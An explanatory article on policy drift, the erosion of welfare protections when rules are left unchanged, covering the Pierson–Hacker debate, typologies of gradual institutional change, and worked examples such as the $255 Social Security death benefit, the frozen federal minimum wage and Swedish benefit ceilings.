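# Policy drift: how protections erode without being cut

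## What is policy drift?

Policy drift happens when a policy's effects change because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change, even though officials still apply the law as before. Political scientists developed the idea in the early 2000s, mostly by studying welfare states, to explain why people were losing protection under programmes that no legislature had cut.

### A payment of $255

Social Security, the American federal pension and insurance programme, pays a lump sum to some families when a worker dies. Congress capped that sum at $255 in 1954. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2024), a briefing by the research staff of Congress, traces the payment's history since then. The payment was set at three times the worker's basic monthly benefit, up to the cap, so at first many families received less than $255. Monthly benefits then rose until even the lowest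 possible payment reached the cap in 1974. The payment has stayed at $255 since, while prices have kept rising. The average payment in 1954 was $208, worth about $2,299 in 2023 dollars, and the median funeral with a viewing and burial cost $8,300 in 2023.

The $255 is the payment's nominal value, the stated sum of money. Its real value is what that sum buys. Social Security's monthly benefits have kept their real value much better because they have indexation, a rule that automatically adjusts an amount in line with prices, wages or both. The lump sum has no such rule, so only a new law can raise it. Raising it would be an example of updating, which means changing a policy's amounts or rules so that it keeps serving its original purpose. Senator Peter Welch's *Social Security Survivor Benefits Equity Act of 2025* (2025) would raise the payment to $2,900 and then tie it to a consumer price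 index. According to the bill's summary, the 1954 cap was worth $3,062 in 2024 money, twelve times what the law now pays.

Congress also cut the same benefit directly in 1981, when it narrowed the list of people who could claim it. The number of payments fell from 1.57 million in 1980 to about 808,000 in 1982. Unlike the loss to inflation, this loss can be traced to a date, a statute and the legislators who voted for it.

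A smaller example is Britain's £10 Christmas Bonus, which pensioners and some benefit claimants have received since 1972. The government skipped the payment in 1975 and 1976, then brought it back at £10. In December 1977 it was worth £4.71 at 1972 prices, according to *Mr Major's Written Parliamentary Answer on the Christmas Bonus* (Major, 1987). The bonus was still £10 in 2025, as Full Fact confirmed in *The Christmas Bonus paid to some on benefits isn't rising* (2025), a fact-check of an online rumour.

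### Pierson's case that welfare states resist cuts

The idea of drift entered the study of welfare states as an objection to a successful theory. In his 1994 book *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, the political scientist Paul Pierson asked why conservative governments that wanted a smaller welfare state had achieved so little retrenchment, or reduction in the protection it gives. He extended his answer to four countries in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996).

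Pierson started from the observation that politicians can claim credit for expanding a programme, but cutting one imposes losses on a specific group of people in exchange for gains spread thinly over everyone else. A pensioner who loses fifty dollars a month will notice, while a taxpayer who saves a few dollars a year may not. The pensioner is also likely to have an organisation to represent her. By the late 1980s the main American association of retired people had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300. Pierson argued that such groups grew up around existing welfare programmes rather than creating them. This is an example of policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics. He added that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians who cut programmes would focus on avoiding blame.

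Pierson drew his evidence from Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden, choosing cases where cuts looked likely. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher governed in a system that concentrates power, and she faced a divided opposition and a fairly strong labour movement that she repeatedly defeated. The share of workers in unions fell from over 55 per cent in 1979 to 35 per cent in 1993. Yet British spending on social security transfers rose from 11.7 per cent of national income in 1980 to 12.2 per cent in 1990. Sweden ran a deficit of more than 14 per cent of national income in 1993 and responded with small cuts, such as lowering unemployment benefit from 90 to 80 per cent of earnings. Despite exceptions such as Thatcher's sale of some 1.5 million public homes to their tenants, Pierson found that none of the four countries had dismantled its welfare state.

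Pierson looked at reforms as well as spending totals, because high unemployment can keep spending up while individual entitlements shrink. He examined moves towards means-testing, transfers of responsibility to the private sector, and large changes in the rules on benefits and eligibility. He counted change as radical roughly when a programme could no longer play its traditional role "because of policy reform". That test excludes programmes that stop playing their role because nobody reformed them.

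### Hacker's reply

Jacob Hacker, a political scientist then at Yale, accepted in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) that big enacted cuts had been rare in the United States, but argued that Americans had still lost a good deal of protection. Researchers who count enacted changes miss what happens while the rules stay the same, and they also miss bills that opponents blocked.

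Hacker's main example was health insurance. The United States relied on employers to cover most working-age people voluntarily, and between 1979 and 1998 the share of workers with insurance from their own employer fell from 66 to 54 per cent. Bill Clinton tried to repair this with his 1993 health plan, which failed in Congress. Hacker observed that this failure counts as a "nonevent" in the conventional approach to retrenchment because the law did not change, but it mattered a great deal to the people who went without insurance.

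Hacker called the standard story "only half-right" but said he was not refuting the finding that large programme reforms are rare. He also admitted that his wider survey of American social policy was impressionistic and that the data needed to settle the question did not yet exist.

Pierson did recognise erosion. In a footnote he noted that the main American cash benefit for poor families was not indexed, so state governments could let it shrink by leaving it alone. Near the end of the article he added that poor indexation makes it easier to let inflation cut benefits. Yet he also wrote that "nondecisions generally favor the welfare state." Most of the disagreement is over that claim, which holds if a programme left alone keeps providing the same protection, but fails when prices or risks change. The two positions have since moved closer. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen,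 2015) treated drift as one of the "hidden faces of institutional change."

### The definition and its elements

In 2004, Hacker defined drift as "changes in the operation or effect of policies" that come without "significant changes in those policies' structure." This definition is broad enough to cover an employer who replaces a guaranteed pension with an investment account, which changes what a policy achieves while the law stays much the same. But Hacker classified that case mostly as conversion, in which someone uses an existing policy for new purposes.

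Sixteen years later, Galvin and Hacker (2020) defined drift more narrowly in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*. On their account, a policy drifts when its results change because of a "failure to update its rules or structures" as the world around it changes. The formal rules and the way officials interpret them must stay the same, and the cause of the different results must come from outside the policy.

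Policy drift therefore has four elements: a rule stays fixed, the context around it changes, the policy's effects change with the context, and nobody updates the rule to compensate. The first and last elements are the same for the $255 payment, but they differ for an indexed pension. The law behind an indexed pension can stay unchanged for thirty years while the amount rises every year, so the rule is fixed but the payment is still updated. The third element matters too, because many changes in context don't alter a rule's effects. Inflation, for example, doesn't erode a law that gives workers three days' leave after a death in the family.

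Judging whether a policy has drifted is awkward because someone has to say what its original purpose was. The death benefit's purpose is documented. Legislators widened access to it in 1950 so that families would not have to spend their monthly survivors' benefits on a burial, and by that standard $255 is close to useless. But the lump sum dates from a time when Social Security paid survivors nothing else, and Jimmy Carter's 1979 budget already called it "largely an anachronism." Anyone who thinks the monthly benefits now meet the need will see an obsolete payment fading out with little harm to anyone. Hacker conceded that analysts should not assume a welfare state ought to adjust to every new circumstance, but he argued that a policy consists of aims as well as means and that its record has to be judged against both.

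Drift is also difficult to prove. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, pointed out that inaction is hard to see, which sets a high bar for anyone studying it. A researcher needs evidence that a policy's effects changed, and also that a realistic update was available and policymakers did not adopt it. Without evidence of that missed update, "drift" could describe any disappointment with an old law.

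### Why blocking is easier than updating

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which some actor can block a change. In American federal legislation, these include the two chambers of Congress, the Senate filibuster and the president's signature. Suppose a bill must clear four such stages and has an independent 70 per cent chance at each. It becomes law about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴), because opponents need to win at only one stage. Real stages are not independent, and a party that controls all of them can move fast, but opponents still have an advantage. Without indexation, supporters need a new law each time prices have risen far enough to erode a protection, while opponents need only keep blocking it.

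Pierson argued, with some reservations, that divided authority helps protect the welfare state because it makes radical reform harder. Hacker replied that the same veto points also obstruct attempts to update a programme. They preserve the existing rule, and whether that also protects people depends on what the rule does if it is left unchanged.

Some proposals would have abolished the death benefit, and others would have raised it. George W. Bush's budget for 2007 proposed abolishing it because it "no longer provides meaningful monetary benefit for survivors", after inflation had eroded its value. Another proposal would have raised it to half of the worker's basic monthly benefit, and another to $2,900 with indexation, at an estimated cost of $39.8 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service reported that none of these had become law as of September 2024, so the benefit survived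 while inflation kept reducing its value. Hacker thinks that much drift involves deliberate blocking, but a stalemate that nobody planned will produce it too.

### Eroding amounts and new risks

Most of the examples so far involve payments that shrink while the rule still covers the same people for the same event. Other forms of drift that Galvin and Hacker list include inspectorates that do not grow with the number of workplaces they inspect, and a growing gap between old rules and new risks, which interested Hacker most. In this last form, people can lose protection even if a benefit keeps its full real value, because it does not cover the things that now go wrong in their lives.

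American social insurance took shape when the main threat to a family's income was that the father would lose his job, fall ill, grow old or die. Since the 1970s women have moved into paid work in large numbers, divorce and single parenthood have become more common, and part-time and temporary jobs have spread. A family that needs two wages is at risk if either earner loses a job, and a separation can ruin it financially even if both adults stay employed. The older programmes can pay out as promised and still not cover these newer risks.

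A legislature can correct for inflation by tying a benefit to a price index. Indexing can't extend coverage to risks or people a programme leaves out, such as the cost of childcare or someone with three part-time jobs who doesn't qualify for unemployment insurance. It is also harder to win the argument that these gaps defeat a programme's purpose. One side can say that unemployment insurance was always meant for people in steady jobs and still does what it was built to do, while the other can say that it was meant for people who lose their income. Neither is obviously misreading the law. Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, a blog essay on Hacker's work, concluded that defenders of the welfare state would have to do more than beat back attacks on Social Security and would also need a plan for updating the rest.

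### Drift that expands a policy

Under this definition, drift can expand a policy's effects as well as shrink them. Galvin and Hacker distinguish contraction, in which a policy's scope or generosity falls, from expansion, in which it rises. Their clearest case of expansion is Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the cash benefit for poor families that Pierson mentioned in his footnote. It began in 1935 as a small scheme to help single mothers stay at home with their children, and its basic structure lasted about six decades. The number of families on it more than tripled between 1962 and 1982 and had quintupled by 1995, as Black southerners moved to northern cities where unskilled work was disappearing, more children were born outside marriage, and campaigns made it less shameful to claim. Courts and legislators made minor changes to the rules during this period, so this is not a pure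 case of drift. Inaction now worked against opponents of the larger programme, who got their revision only in 1996, when Congress replaced it.

Each label describes only one dimension of a policy, so no single label fully describes this programme, whose rolls grew while inflation reduced the real value of what each family received. Pierson noted that real benefits fell more under Carter, when inflation was high, than under Ronald Reagan, whose administration had openly set out to cut them.

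## How does drift differ from other kinds of gradual institutional change?

Drift is one of several ways an institution can change gradually. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen listed five, including drift, in a 2005 book they edited, which included a chapter by Hacker. Political scientists use "institution" to mean any lasting set of rules that shapes how people behave, such as a pension law or a parliament.

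### Change without a shock

Streeck and Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) described small changes that add up to a transformation. Streeck and Thelen were arguing against the common view that an institution stays much the same until an outside shock, such as a war, disrupts it and something new replaces it. On that view, institutions are stable because people build careers, skills and expectations around existing rules, which makes the rules hard to abandon. Streeck and Thelen complained in their *Introduction* that this view left researchers badly equipped to study what was happening in rich democracies. Researchers tended to understate how much had changed, or to record every change as a minor adjustment that kept the old system going.

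Giovanni Capoccia's *When do institutions "bite"?* summarises Streeck and Thelen's reasoning before criticising it. They saw an institution as an ongoing conflict between the people who make its rules and the people who are supposed to follow them. Rule-makers can't foresee every situation or fully control how others apply their rules, and the people subject to a rule may resist it. There is always a gap between a rule as written and what people do with it, and small departures from the rule can accumulate.

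*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen 2010) describes how the British House of Lords changed slowly but substantially. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish the chamber but never did, despite several later chances. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary peers around 2000. By 2006, a house built for hereditary landowners had become a significant defender of civil liberties. Parliament made each of these reforms openly, so gradual change need not involve inaction. Sudden change can also be limited in its effects, and Guardiancich (2011) noted that Streeck and Thelen had left open how to interpret such cases.

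### The five types

Displacement happens when one set of rules replaces another. It can happen overnight in a revolution, or slowly as people defect. In China and Cuba, market institutions have competed with state-controlled ones and drawn more and more people away from them. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog post on the 2005 typology, gives the example of market liberalisation in the 1980s, when arrangements that had long existed in a minor role became dominant.

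Layering means adding a new policy beside an old one in a way that changes how the old one works. For example, a legislature that adds vouchers to a system of neighbourhood schools leaves those schools in place, but over time the vouchers may weaken them and the local funding they depend on.

Drift, as Hacker described it, is change by inaction. Mahoney and Thelen give an example from Japanese elections. As voters moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party neglected to move parliamentary seats with them. Rural votes came to count for more, which helped keep the party in power.

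Conversion means reinterpreting an existing policy, or applying it differently, so that it serves new purposes. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts acting "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also in restraint of trade, and used the act against unions.

Exhaustion is the gradual failure of an institution that people have stretched too far. Suppose employers use a publicly funded early-retirement scheme to shed older workers. Contributions have to rise to pay for it, which makes labour more expensive and gives employers a reason to shed more workers. *Liberalization by Exhaustion*, a study of Germany's welfare state and vocational training system, traced a process of this kind, in which overextended resources helped turn a balanced, consensual relationship between the state, employers and unions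 into an unequal and hostile one. Exhaustion results from how the institution itself operates, whereas a drifting policy loses its effect because something outside it has changed, though the two can look alike. Mahoney and Thelen left exhaustion out when they reworked the list of types of gradual change in 2010.

Drift and conversion are harder to tell apart, since in both the text of the rule stays the same while its effects change. Hacker and colleagues distinguished them in 2015 by what people do with the rule: in drift they hold it in place while its context shifts, and in conversion they redirect it. The two also require different work from people who want the change. An opponent of the minimum wage only has to stop Congress from raising it, while the corporations had to win a court case over what four words meant. Drift is likely only when the policy's effects are sensitive to outside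 conditions, its design does not provide for updating, and opponents can block an update. The 2015 chapter described drifting rules as "deliberately" held in place, which is narrower than Hacker's original account, in which drift could be accidental.

### Hacker's grid

In 2004, Hacker had already offered a way to predict which type of change to expect. He imagined a person who wants to change an existing policy and can either work within it or try to get it rewritten. The person's choice depends on how easily the existing policy can serve the new aim and how hard it would be to replace.

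How easily a policy can be changed from within depends mostly on the policy itself. Public pensions are hard to change this way because they follow detailed formulas that leave officials little to decide, and organised pensioners defend them. American tax breaks for workplace benefits are near the other extreme, because employers choose whether to offer benefits, which ones, and to whom. How hard it is to replace a policy depends mostly on the political system, including its veto points and the distance between its parties. Hacker combined these two barriers in a table, with an example from American social policy in each cell.

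| | Hard to convert from inside (low discretion, strong supporters) | Easy to convert from inside (high discretion, weak supporters) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to change formally** | Drift: existing public programmes and private benefits protect people against fewer of their risks | Conversion: employers restructure subsidised workplace benefits |
| **Easy to change formally** | Layering: new tax subsidies for private retirement accounts | Revision: the 1996 welfare reform |

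Drift is in the top left, where officials can't adapt a policy to new purposes or problems and legislators can't agree to rewrite it, so the policy stays the same while its circumstances change. The bottom left includes the tax breaks for private accounts that conservatives created to compete with Social Security. At several points between the early 1980s and the early 2000s, they had enough votes to pass new laws but not enough to dismantle the programme. Aid to Families with Dependent Children is in the bottom right because its recipients were poor and badly organised, and could not unite to defend it when Congress replaced it.

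Hacker's "textbook example" of drift was a clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which Congress passed in 1974 mainly to regulate pensions. The clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation, and hardly anyone noticed it at the time. Corporations then rushed to set up such plans, partly to escape regulation and partly to avoid sharing medical risks with other firms. When states tried to extend health coverage, the exemption hindered them. Employers now only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

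The example fits Hacker's 2004 definition better than the narrower one from 2020, which requires the change to have a cause outside the policy. Here, much of the change was in employers' behaviour as they responded to the clause itself.

The columns of the grid also combine discretion and political support, but a policy can fit one column on discretion and the other on support. Officials have no say over the amount of the $255 death benefit, which puts it on the left, but there is little sign that a powerful constituency supports it, which puts it on the right.

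### Mahoney and Thelen's grid

Mahoney and Thelen adapted Hacker's grid to cover all kinds of institutions. Their rows show whether defenders of the status quo have strong or weak means of blocking change. This can vary between institutions in the same country, since an independent central bank may be able to block a financial reform but cannot block a welfare reform. Their columns show how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules. For example, if unemployment benefit depends on "actively seeking work", somebody has to decide what counts. They also named the kind of person, or change agent, most likely to thrive in each setting.

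| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto possibilities** | Layering, by subversives | Drift, by parasitic symbionts |
| **Weak veto possibilities** | Displacement, by insurrectionaries | Conversion, by opportunists |

The agents are defined by whether they want to preserve the institution and whether they follow its rules. Insurrectionaries do neither, and openly try to overthrow it. Subversives follow the rules while hoping to replace the institution. In Brazil, activists who wanted municipalities to run the health system worked inside the military dictatorship's centralised system and built up local alternatives until they could replace it.

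Symbionts want the institution to survive but break its rules or betray the purpose of those rules. Parasitic symbionts use it for their own gain. In Kenya, swindlers exploited a new system of land documents by selling forgeries, and politicians neglected the problem or joined in. Each fraud relied on public trust in documents and helped to destroy it. Mutualistic symbionts also bend the rules, but in ways that keep the institution working and may win it new supporters.

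Opportunists have no fixed view of the institution and use whatever it allows. France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws in 1982 to strengthen unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker.

### The conflict over discretion

Hacker's table and Mahoney and Thelen's table differ in every cell, and they seem to contradict each other on drift. Both place drift where change is easy to block, but Hacker expects it where officials have little discretion, while Mahoney and Thelen expect it where officials have a lot.

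Some of the conflict comes from different definitions of a veto. Hacker was thinking of vetoes over legislation. Mahoney and Thelen also include the power to block changes in how people apply a law, so defenders with strong vetoes can prevent conversion as well as repeal, which leaves layering and drift as the likely outcomes.

Mahoney and Thelen also counted more things as drift than Hacker did. For example, presidents have differed widely in how vigorously the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator, enforced the same laws. Mahoney and Thelen treated a gap between a rule and its enforcement as drift when it came from neglect, which is possible only if officials have some choice about enforcing the rule. Under Hacker's grid, a deliberate decision to go easy on employers would more naturally count as conversion. Galvin and Hacker's later definition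 also excludes such a decision from drift if officials have changed how they interpret the law.

There is still disagreement about how rigid rules affect drift. Mahoney and Thelen wrote that drift is less likely where there is very little discretion in enforcement, but the death benefit has drifted for decades with no discretion over its amount. Their own Japanese example also fits this claim poorly. The drift there required politicians to leave the distribution of seats alone, but it did not require any official to interpret or enforce a rule loosely.

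Hackett offers more evidence for Hacker's side in *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023), which identifies two kinds of rigidity that produce drift in American law. In "interval freezing", legislators fix a number. The $200 tax that Congress imposed on machine guns and certain other firearms in 1934 was worth more than $4,000 in today's money and made them too expensive for most people, but it was still $200 in 2023. In "categorical freezing", legislators fix who or what belongs to a category. Many states took the vote away from people convicted of felonies long before mass imprisonment, and the number of people disenfranchised rose from 1.17 million in 1976 to 6.1 million in 2016.

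These cases show that rigid rules can drift, but not that they drift more often than flexible ones, because Hackett did not set out to compare the two. A study of labour law by Snead, which Hackett cites, comes closer to testing this. It found that the Supreme Court contributed to drift by removing ambiguity from the law and restricting what officials could do. Less discretion led to more drift there, as Hacker would expect. Hacker's grid seems the better guide to frozen sums and categories, and Mahoney and Thelen's to rules that depend on enforcement.

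Mahoney and Thelen's types of change agent are also hard to apply to drift. A senator who dislikes a benefit and blocks every increase obeys the rules while hoping the programme withers. By their definitions, the senator is a subversive, the type they associate mainly with layering, although they add that subversives may encourage neglect. The type they associate with drift, the parasitic symbiont, fits a Kenyan land swindler better than a legislator who votes against increases.

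### The minimum wage on both grids

The federal minimum wage has two parts that belong in different columns: an hourly rate, and the inspectors who make employers pay it.

The federal minimum wage leaves officials almost nothing to interpret, and opponents in Congress have several chances to block an increase. Hacker's grid therefore predicts drift, while Mahoney and Thelen's predicts layering. Both have happened to some extent. The rate reached $7.25 in 2009, and by 2022 inflation had cut its value by 27.4 per cent, according to figures Hackett cites. Many states have also added higher minimum wages of their own. But in Mahoney and Thelen's account of layering, people add new rules because they can't get rid of the old ones, whereas these states were making up for a federal rate they thought too low.

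Enforcement involves much more discretion, since officials choose which employers to investigate and how hard to press them. With strong vetoes, Hacker's grid now predicts conversion, such as an administration redirecting the agency, while Mahoney and Thelen's predicts drift. Hackett, drawing on Galvin's research, reports that the agency has the same number of investigators as in 1948 but six times the caseload. That looks like drift, as Mahoney and Thelen would expect, but it doesn't depend on anyone using discretion to enforce the law less strictly, because the agency would reach a smaller share of cases even if every investigator worked as hard as ever. Hackett classes a fixed headcount as another frozen number.

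If vetoes became much weaker, perhaps because the Senate abolished the filibuster, Hacker's grid would predict layering for the minimum wage rate and revision for its enforcement. Mahoney and Thelen's grid would predict displacement for the rate and conversion for enforcement. Supporters of the minimum wage would probably start by passing an ordinary increase, which none of these terms obviously describes. Hacker's "revision" includes formal reform, but he placed it in the column for policies that are easy to convert, and the rate isn't one of those. Both grids are better at classifying the options of people who want to change what a policy does than the options of people who want to keep it working.

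### Do the types explain anything?

In *Continuity and change in social policy*, Béland and Powell (2016) repeated Béland's 2010 objection that the concepts of conversion, layering and drift often describe a change without explaining it. Saying that the minimum wage drifted means that its effects changed while the rule stayed the same. It doesn't explain why Congress raised the wage in some years and left it alone in others. Béland and Powell also complained that researchers have no agreed standard for how large a change must be to count as significant.

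In *Ideas and Institutional Change in Social Security*, Béland (2007) found the three concepts useful for the history of the American programme, but argued that a full account also needs a systematic analysis of people's ideas. Béland and Powell suggested process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to see whether a particular idea influenced it. This would help with a case like the death benefit, where it matters whether legislators saw $255 as a broken promise or as a relic they could safely ignore.

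Mahoney and Thelen had already written that theorists must go "beyond classification", and their grid was an attempt to do so. In it, the political setting and the nature of the rules favour a certain kind of agent, who brings about a certain kind of change. Hacker also meant his grid to make predictions. This is a fair reply to the charge that the grids only describe, because predictions can turn out wrong, as Mahoney and Thelen's prediction about rigid rules seems to have done. The grids are weaker on timing, because veto points tend to stay the same for decades and so can't easily explain why a legislature updates a policy regularly for years and then stops. The argument also risks being circular if a researcher identifies someone as a parasite from the same behaviour that the label is supposed to explain.

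Capoccia worried instead that if people are always reinterpreting, neglecting and working around institutions, it becomes unclear what the institutions themselves do. Theories of gradual change also have trouble recognising real stability, because they tend to assume that drift or conversion is happening beneath stable formal rules. Capoccia granted that discretion and vetoes capture part of an institution's influence. But he thought the grids mainly describe the strategies of powerful people, even though the theories behind them also rely on change from below, when people stop complying or political coalitions shift.

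Capoccia proposed two conditions under which institutions resist change. The first is that many connected laws use the same categories, so that the public absorbs them and judges and officials risk their reputations by departing from them. West Germany's 1949 constitution and a series of later statutes and court rulings, for example, all made the same distinction between legitimate politics and threats to the democratic order. The political vetting of civil servants caused fierce controversy in the 1970s, but according to Capoccia such disputes did not substantially alter how officials and courts interpreted the rules. The second condition is control over timing. People in charge of an institution can sometimes delay reform until the public has lost interest and the coalition for reform has fallen apart.

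Mahoney and Thelen had anticipated some of this. They argued that institutions can last, but that lasting takes work, as when Suharto kept power in Indonesia for decades by building one supporting coalition after another. Capoccia acknowledged that theories of gradual change never claimed to cover every case, and offered his two conditions as additions to them.

He used his point about timing to explain stability, but it also applies to drift. A government that puts off reforming an unindexed pension lets inflation erode its value.

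Capoccia also doubted that scholars could settle whether a gradual change amounts to a transformation, because the answer depends on what they think the institution is basically for. Streeck himself had compared the question to asking whether a glass is half full or half empty.

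## How much do protections lose when their rules stand still?

It is easy to calculate how much value a fixed sum of money has lost to inflation, although scholars may never agree on when gradual change amounts to a transformation. Losses of scope, where new risks fall outside old rules, are harder to measure, and some of the best-known estimates have not held up well.

### The arithmetic of a fixed sum

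If a law fixes a payment at N and prices rise at a steady annual rate of π, the payment's real value after t years is N / (1 + π)^t. After 20 years of 3 per cent inflation, a payment of 100 is worth 100 / 1.806, or about 55, in real terms. At that rate, the payment loses half its value in about 23 years.

| Annual inflation | Value of 100 after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Years until value halves |
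|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | 67 | 55 | 35 |
| 3% | 74 | 55 | 41 | 23 |
| 5% | 61 | 38 | 23 | 14 |
| 10% | 39 | 15 | 6 | 7 |

When prices rise, a fixed sum always loses a smaller percentage of its value than the percentage by which prices rose. If prices go up by 50 per cent, the sum loses a third of its value, and legislators have to raise it by 50 per cent to restore that value. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026), American consumer prices rose by 22 per cent in five years, so any fixed dollar amount lost 18 per cent of its value. At 3 per cent annual inflation, the same loss would have taken nearly seven years.

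The formula gives the loss at a single date, but recipients also lose money in the years before it. Someone who receives 100 at the end of each year for 20 years gets 2,000 in total. With 3 per cent inflation, that money is worth about 1,488 at the original prices, roughly a quarter less. If the legislature then restores the payment to its original real value, a chart of that value will show a full recovery, but the recipient won't get the missing 512 back unless the law also provides arrears.

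### Prices or wages?

A benefit that keeps up with prices can still fall behind wages. If wages grow faster than prices by a rate g each year, the ratio of a price-indexed benefit to the average wage is multiplied by 1 / (1 + g)^t after t years. If real wages grow by 1.5 per cent a year, a price-indexed pension that starts at 40 per cent of the average wage falls to about 26 per cent after 30 years. The pensioner can buy the same things as before, but her income has fallen much further behind that of her working neighbours.

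How far a benefit tied to prices falls behind incomes depends on the country and the decade. Paulus, Sutherland and Tasseva (2019), in *Indexing Out of Poverty?*, compared prices with average market incomes (incomes before taxes and benefits). In Estonia, market incomes rose by 135 per cent between 2001 and 2011, while prices rose by 49 per cent. A benefit tied exactly to prices would have lost 36 per cent of its value relative to those incomes. In Italy, prices rose slightly faster than incomes over the same decade, so the same benefit would have gained about 3 per cent. Halaschak (2026), in *Wage growth lags inflation, making the affordability crisis feel even more acute*, reported that American wages were also lagging behind prices in the autumn of 2026.

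The right benchmark depends on the policy's purpose. Prices are the better test for a benefit meant to pay for a basic basket of goods, and wages for one meant to stop people falling too far below everyone else. The earlier difficulty about a policy's original purpose therefore matters here too, because a comparison with prices will often show no drift where a comparison with wages shows a lot.

### The federal minimum wage

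Congress last voted to raise the American federal minimum wage in 2007, and the final step of that increase took it to $7.25 in July 2009. By July 2026 this was the longest freeze since the minimum wage began in 1938, and its real value was the lowest in seven decades, according to *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low*, a note from CEPR, a left-leaning research centre. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Minimum Wage* counts 22 increases since 1938. The real value has always fallen between increases, so the current decline is unusual for its length.

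Estimates of how much value the minimum wage has lost since 2009 range from 30 to 36 per cent, mostly because they use different price indexes and end at different dates. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, put the loss at 30 per cent in 2026. Its series, *Real value of the minimum wage*, uses a "chained" index for the years since 2000, which usually rises more slowly than the standard consumer price index because it allows for shoppers switching to cheaper goods when prices change. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would prefer no minimum wage, used the standard index, which rose by 50.2 per cent between January 2010 and January 2026. That implies a loss of 33 per cent. Inflation then picked up, and the standard index reached 335.1 in May 2026, compared with 215.4 in July 2009 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), which brings the loss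 to about 36 per cent. A minimum wage tied to that index since July 2009 would have been around $11.28 in May 2026.

The measured loss also depends on the starting year. Campaigners like to compare today's rate of $7.25 with the 1968 rate of $1.60, which the Economic Policy Institute values at $12.62 in 2026 dollars. On that comparison the minimum wage has lost 43 per cent of its value, but its value peaked in 1968, so any other starting year would make the fall look smaller. Cato's average over the whole history of the federal minimum, $9.92 in January 2026 dollars, is a fairer baseline, and today's rate is 27 per cent below it.

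The minimum wage has fallen further relative to other people's pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation and the Real Minimum Wage* puts it at 54 per cent of average hourly earnings for private-sector workers below management level in 1968, the only year it exceeded half. Later increases brought it to between 34 and 47 per cent. A 2014 update of the fact sheet puts it at 36 per cent in November 2013, when average earnings were $20.31 an hour. The federal minimum has also fallen relative to the median wage, the wage of the worker in the middle, from about 61 per cent in 1968, according to the Economic Policy Institute, to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Cato.

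Cato accepts that the federal rate has eroded but denies that American workers have lost a third of their wage floor, because states and cities can set higher minimums. Its researchers averaged the highest minimum wage that applied in each of 131 places, weighted by working-age population. The average rose from $7.45 in January 2010 to $12.13 in January 2026, an increase of 8.4 per cent after inflation. Without California, New York, Washington state and the District of Columbia, the 2026 average was $10.85, about what was needed to keep up with prices since 2010.

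Cato is right that the federal minimum wage is a poor guide to what most Americans are legally owed, but an average also doesn't show who lost. Twenty states still use the federal rate, and by Cato's count 37.5 per cent of working-age Americans live under it. The real value of their legal minimum fell by the full third. These people are concentrated in the South, where, according to CEPR, about a quarter of workers in Mississippi and Louisiana earned less than $15 an hour.

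It is less clear how much those workers lost in actual pay. Cato reports that only 1 per cent of American workers earned $7.25 or less in 2024, because employers mostly had to offer more. That limits the direct harm from the freeze, although it also means the federal law now protects hardly anybody's wage. A higher floor would have raised pay for some people and, in Cato's view, taken jobs or hours from young and unskilled workers. Economists disagree about how large those losses would have been. Inflation figures can't resolve the disagreement, because they measure how much of the protection has gone, not whether people are worse off without it.

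### Other frozen amounts

When Congress replaced Aid to Families with Dependent Children in 1996, it gave states a block grant, a fixed annual sum to spend on cash welfare and related services. The federal grant has stayed at about $16.5 billion a year. Consumer prices had more than doubled by May 2026, so the grant bought about 47 per cent of what it did in 1996, without any further vote to cut it. Each family's payment did not necessarily fall by the same proportion, because the number of families receiving cash fell steeply after 1996 and states moved much of the money to other uses.

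A frozen eligibility limit can also shrink a programme by excluding people. Supplemental Security Income is a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled. Recipients can have no more than $2,000 in countable assets, or $3,000 for a couple, and those limits have not changed since 1989. To match its 1989 value, the limit for a single person would have needed to be about $5,400 in May 2026.

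The payment itself is indexed to prices, and the federal maximum for one person rose from $368 a month in 1989 to $994 in 2026. A recipient could hold savings worth more than five months of benefit in 1989 but can now hold only about two months' worth. The payment amount doesn't show this damage from inflation. People whose savings exceed the limit get nothing, even if the same savings, adjusted for inflation, would have been allowed in 1989.

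Sweden, which has one of the world's larger welfare states, indexes pensions but not child benefit. Child benefit stood at 1,050 kronor a month from the mid-2000s until March 2018, when the government raised it to 1,250. The 19 per cent increase slightly more than made up for the rise in prices since 2006. By 2025 prices had risen by roughly another quarter and the benefit was still 1,250 kronor, so it had lost about a fifth of its value. This pattern resembles the older history of the American minimum wage, which lost value for long periods and was occasionally raised to make up for it.

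Swedish unemployment insurance eroded because its ceiling lagged behind wages. The insurance was supposed to replace 80 per cent of a worker's previous earnings, up to a daily maximum that was 680 kronor for much of the period from 2002 to 2015. With that maximum, only people earning up to about 18,700 kronor a month could receive the full 80 per cent. By 2014 the average monthly salary was over 31,000 kronor, and a worker on that salary would have received less than half of it. The rules still specified 80 per cent, but most full-time workers would have received a smaller share. In 2015 the government raised the maximum to 910 kronor for the first 100 days of benefit. Wage growth is the main cause of this kind of erosion, so it can happen even when prices are flat.

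### Erosion across whole systems in Europe

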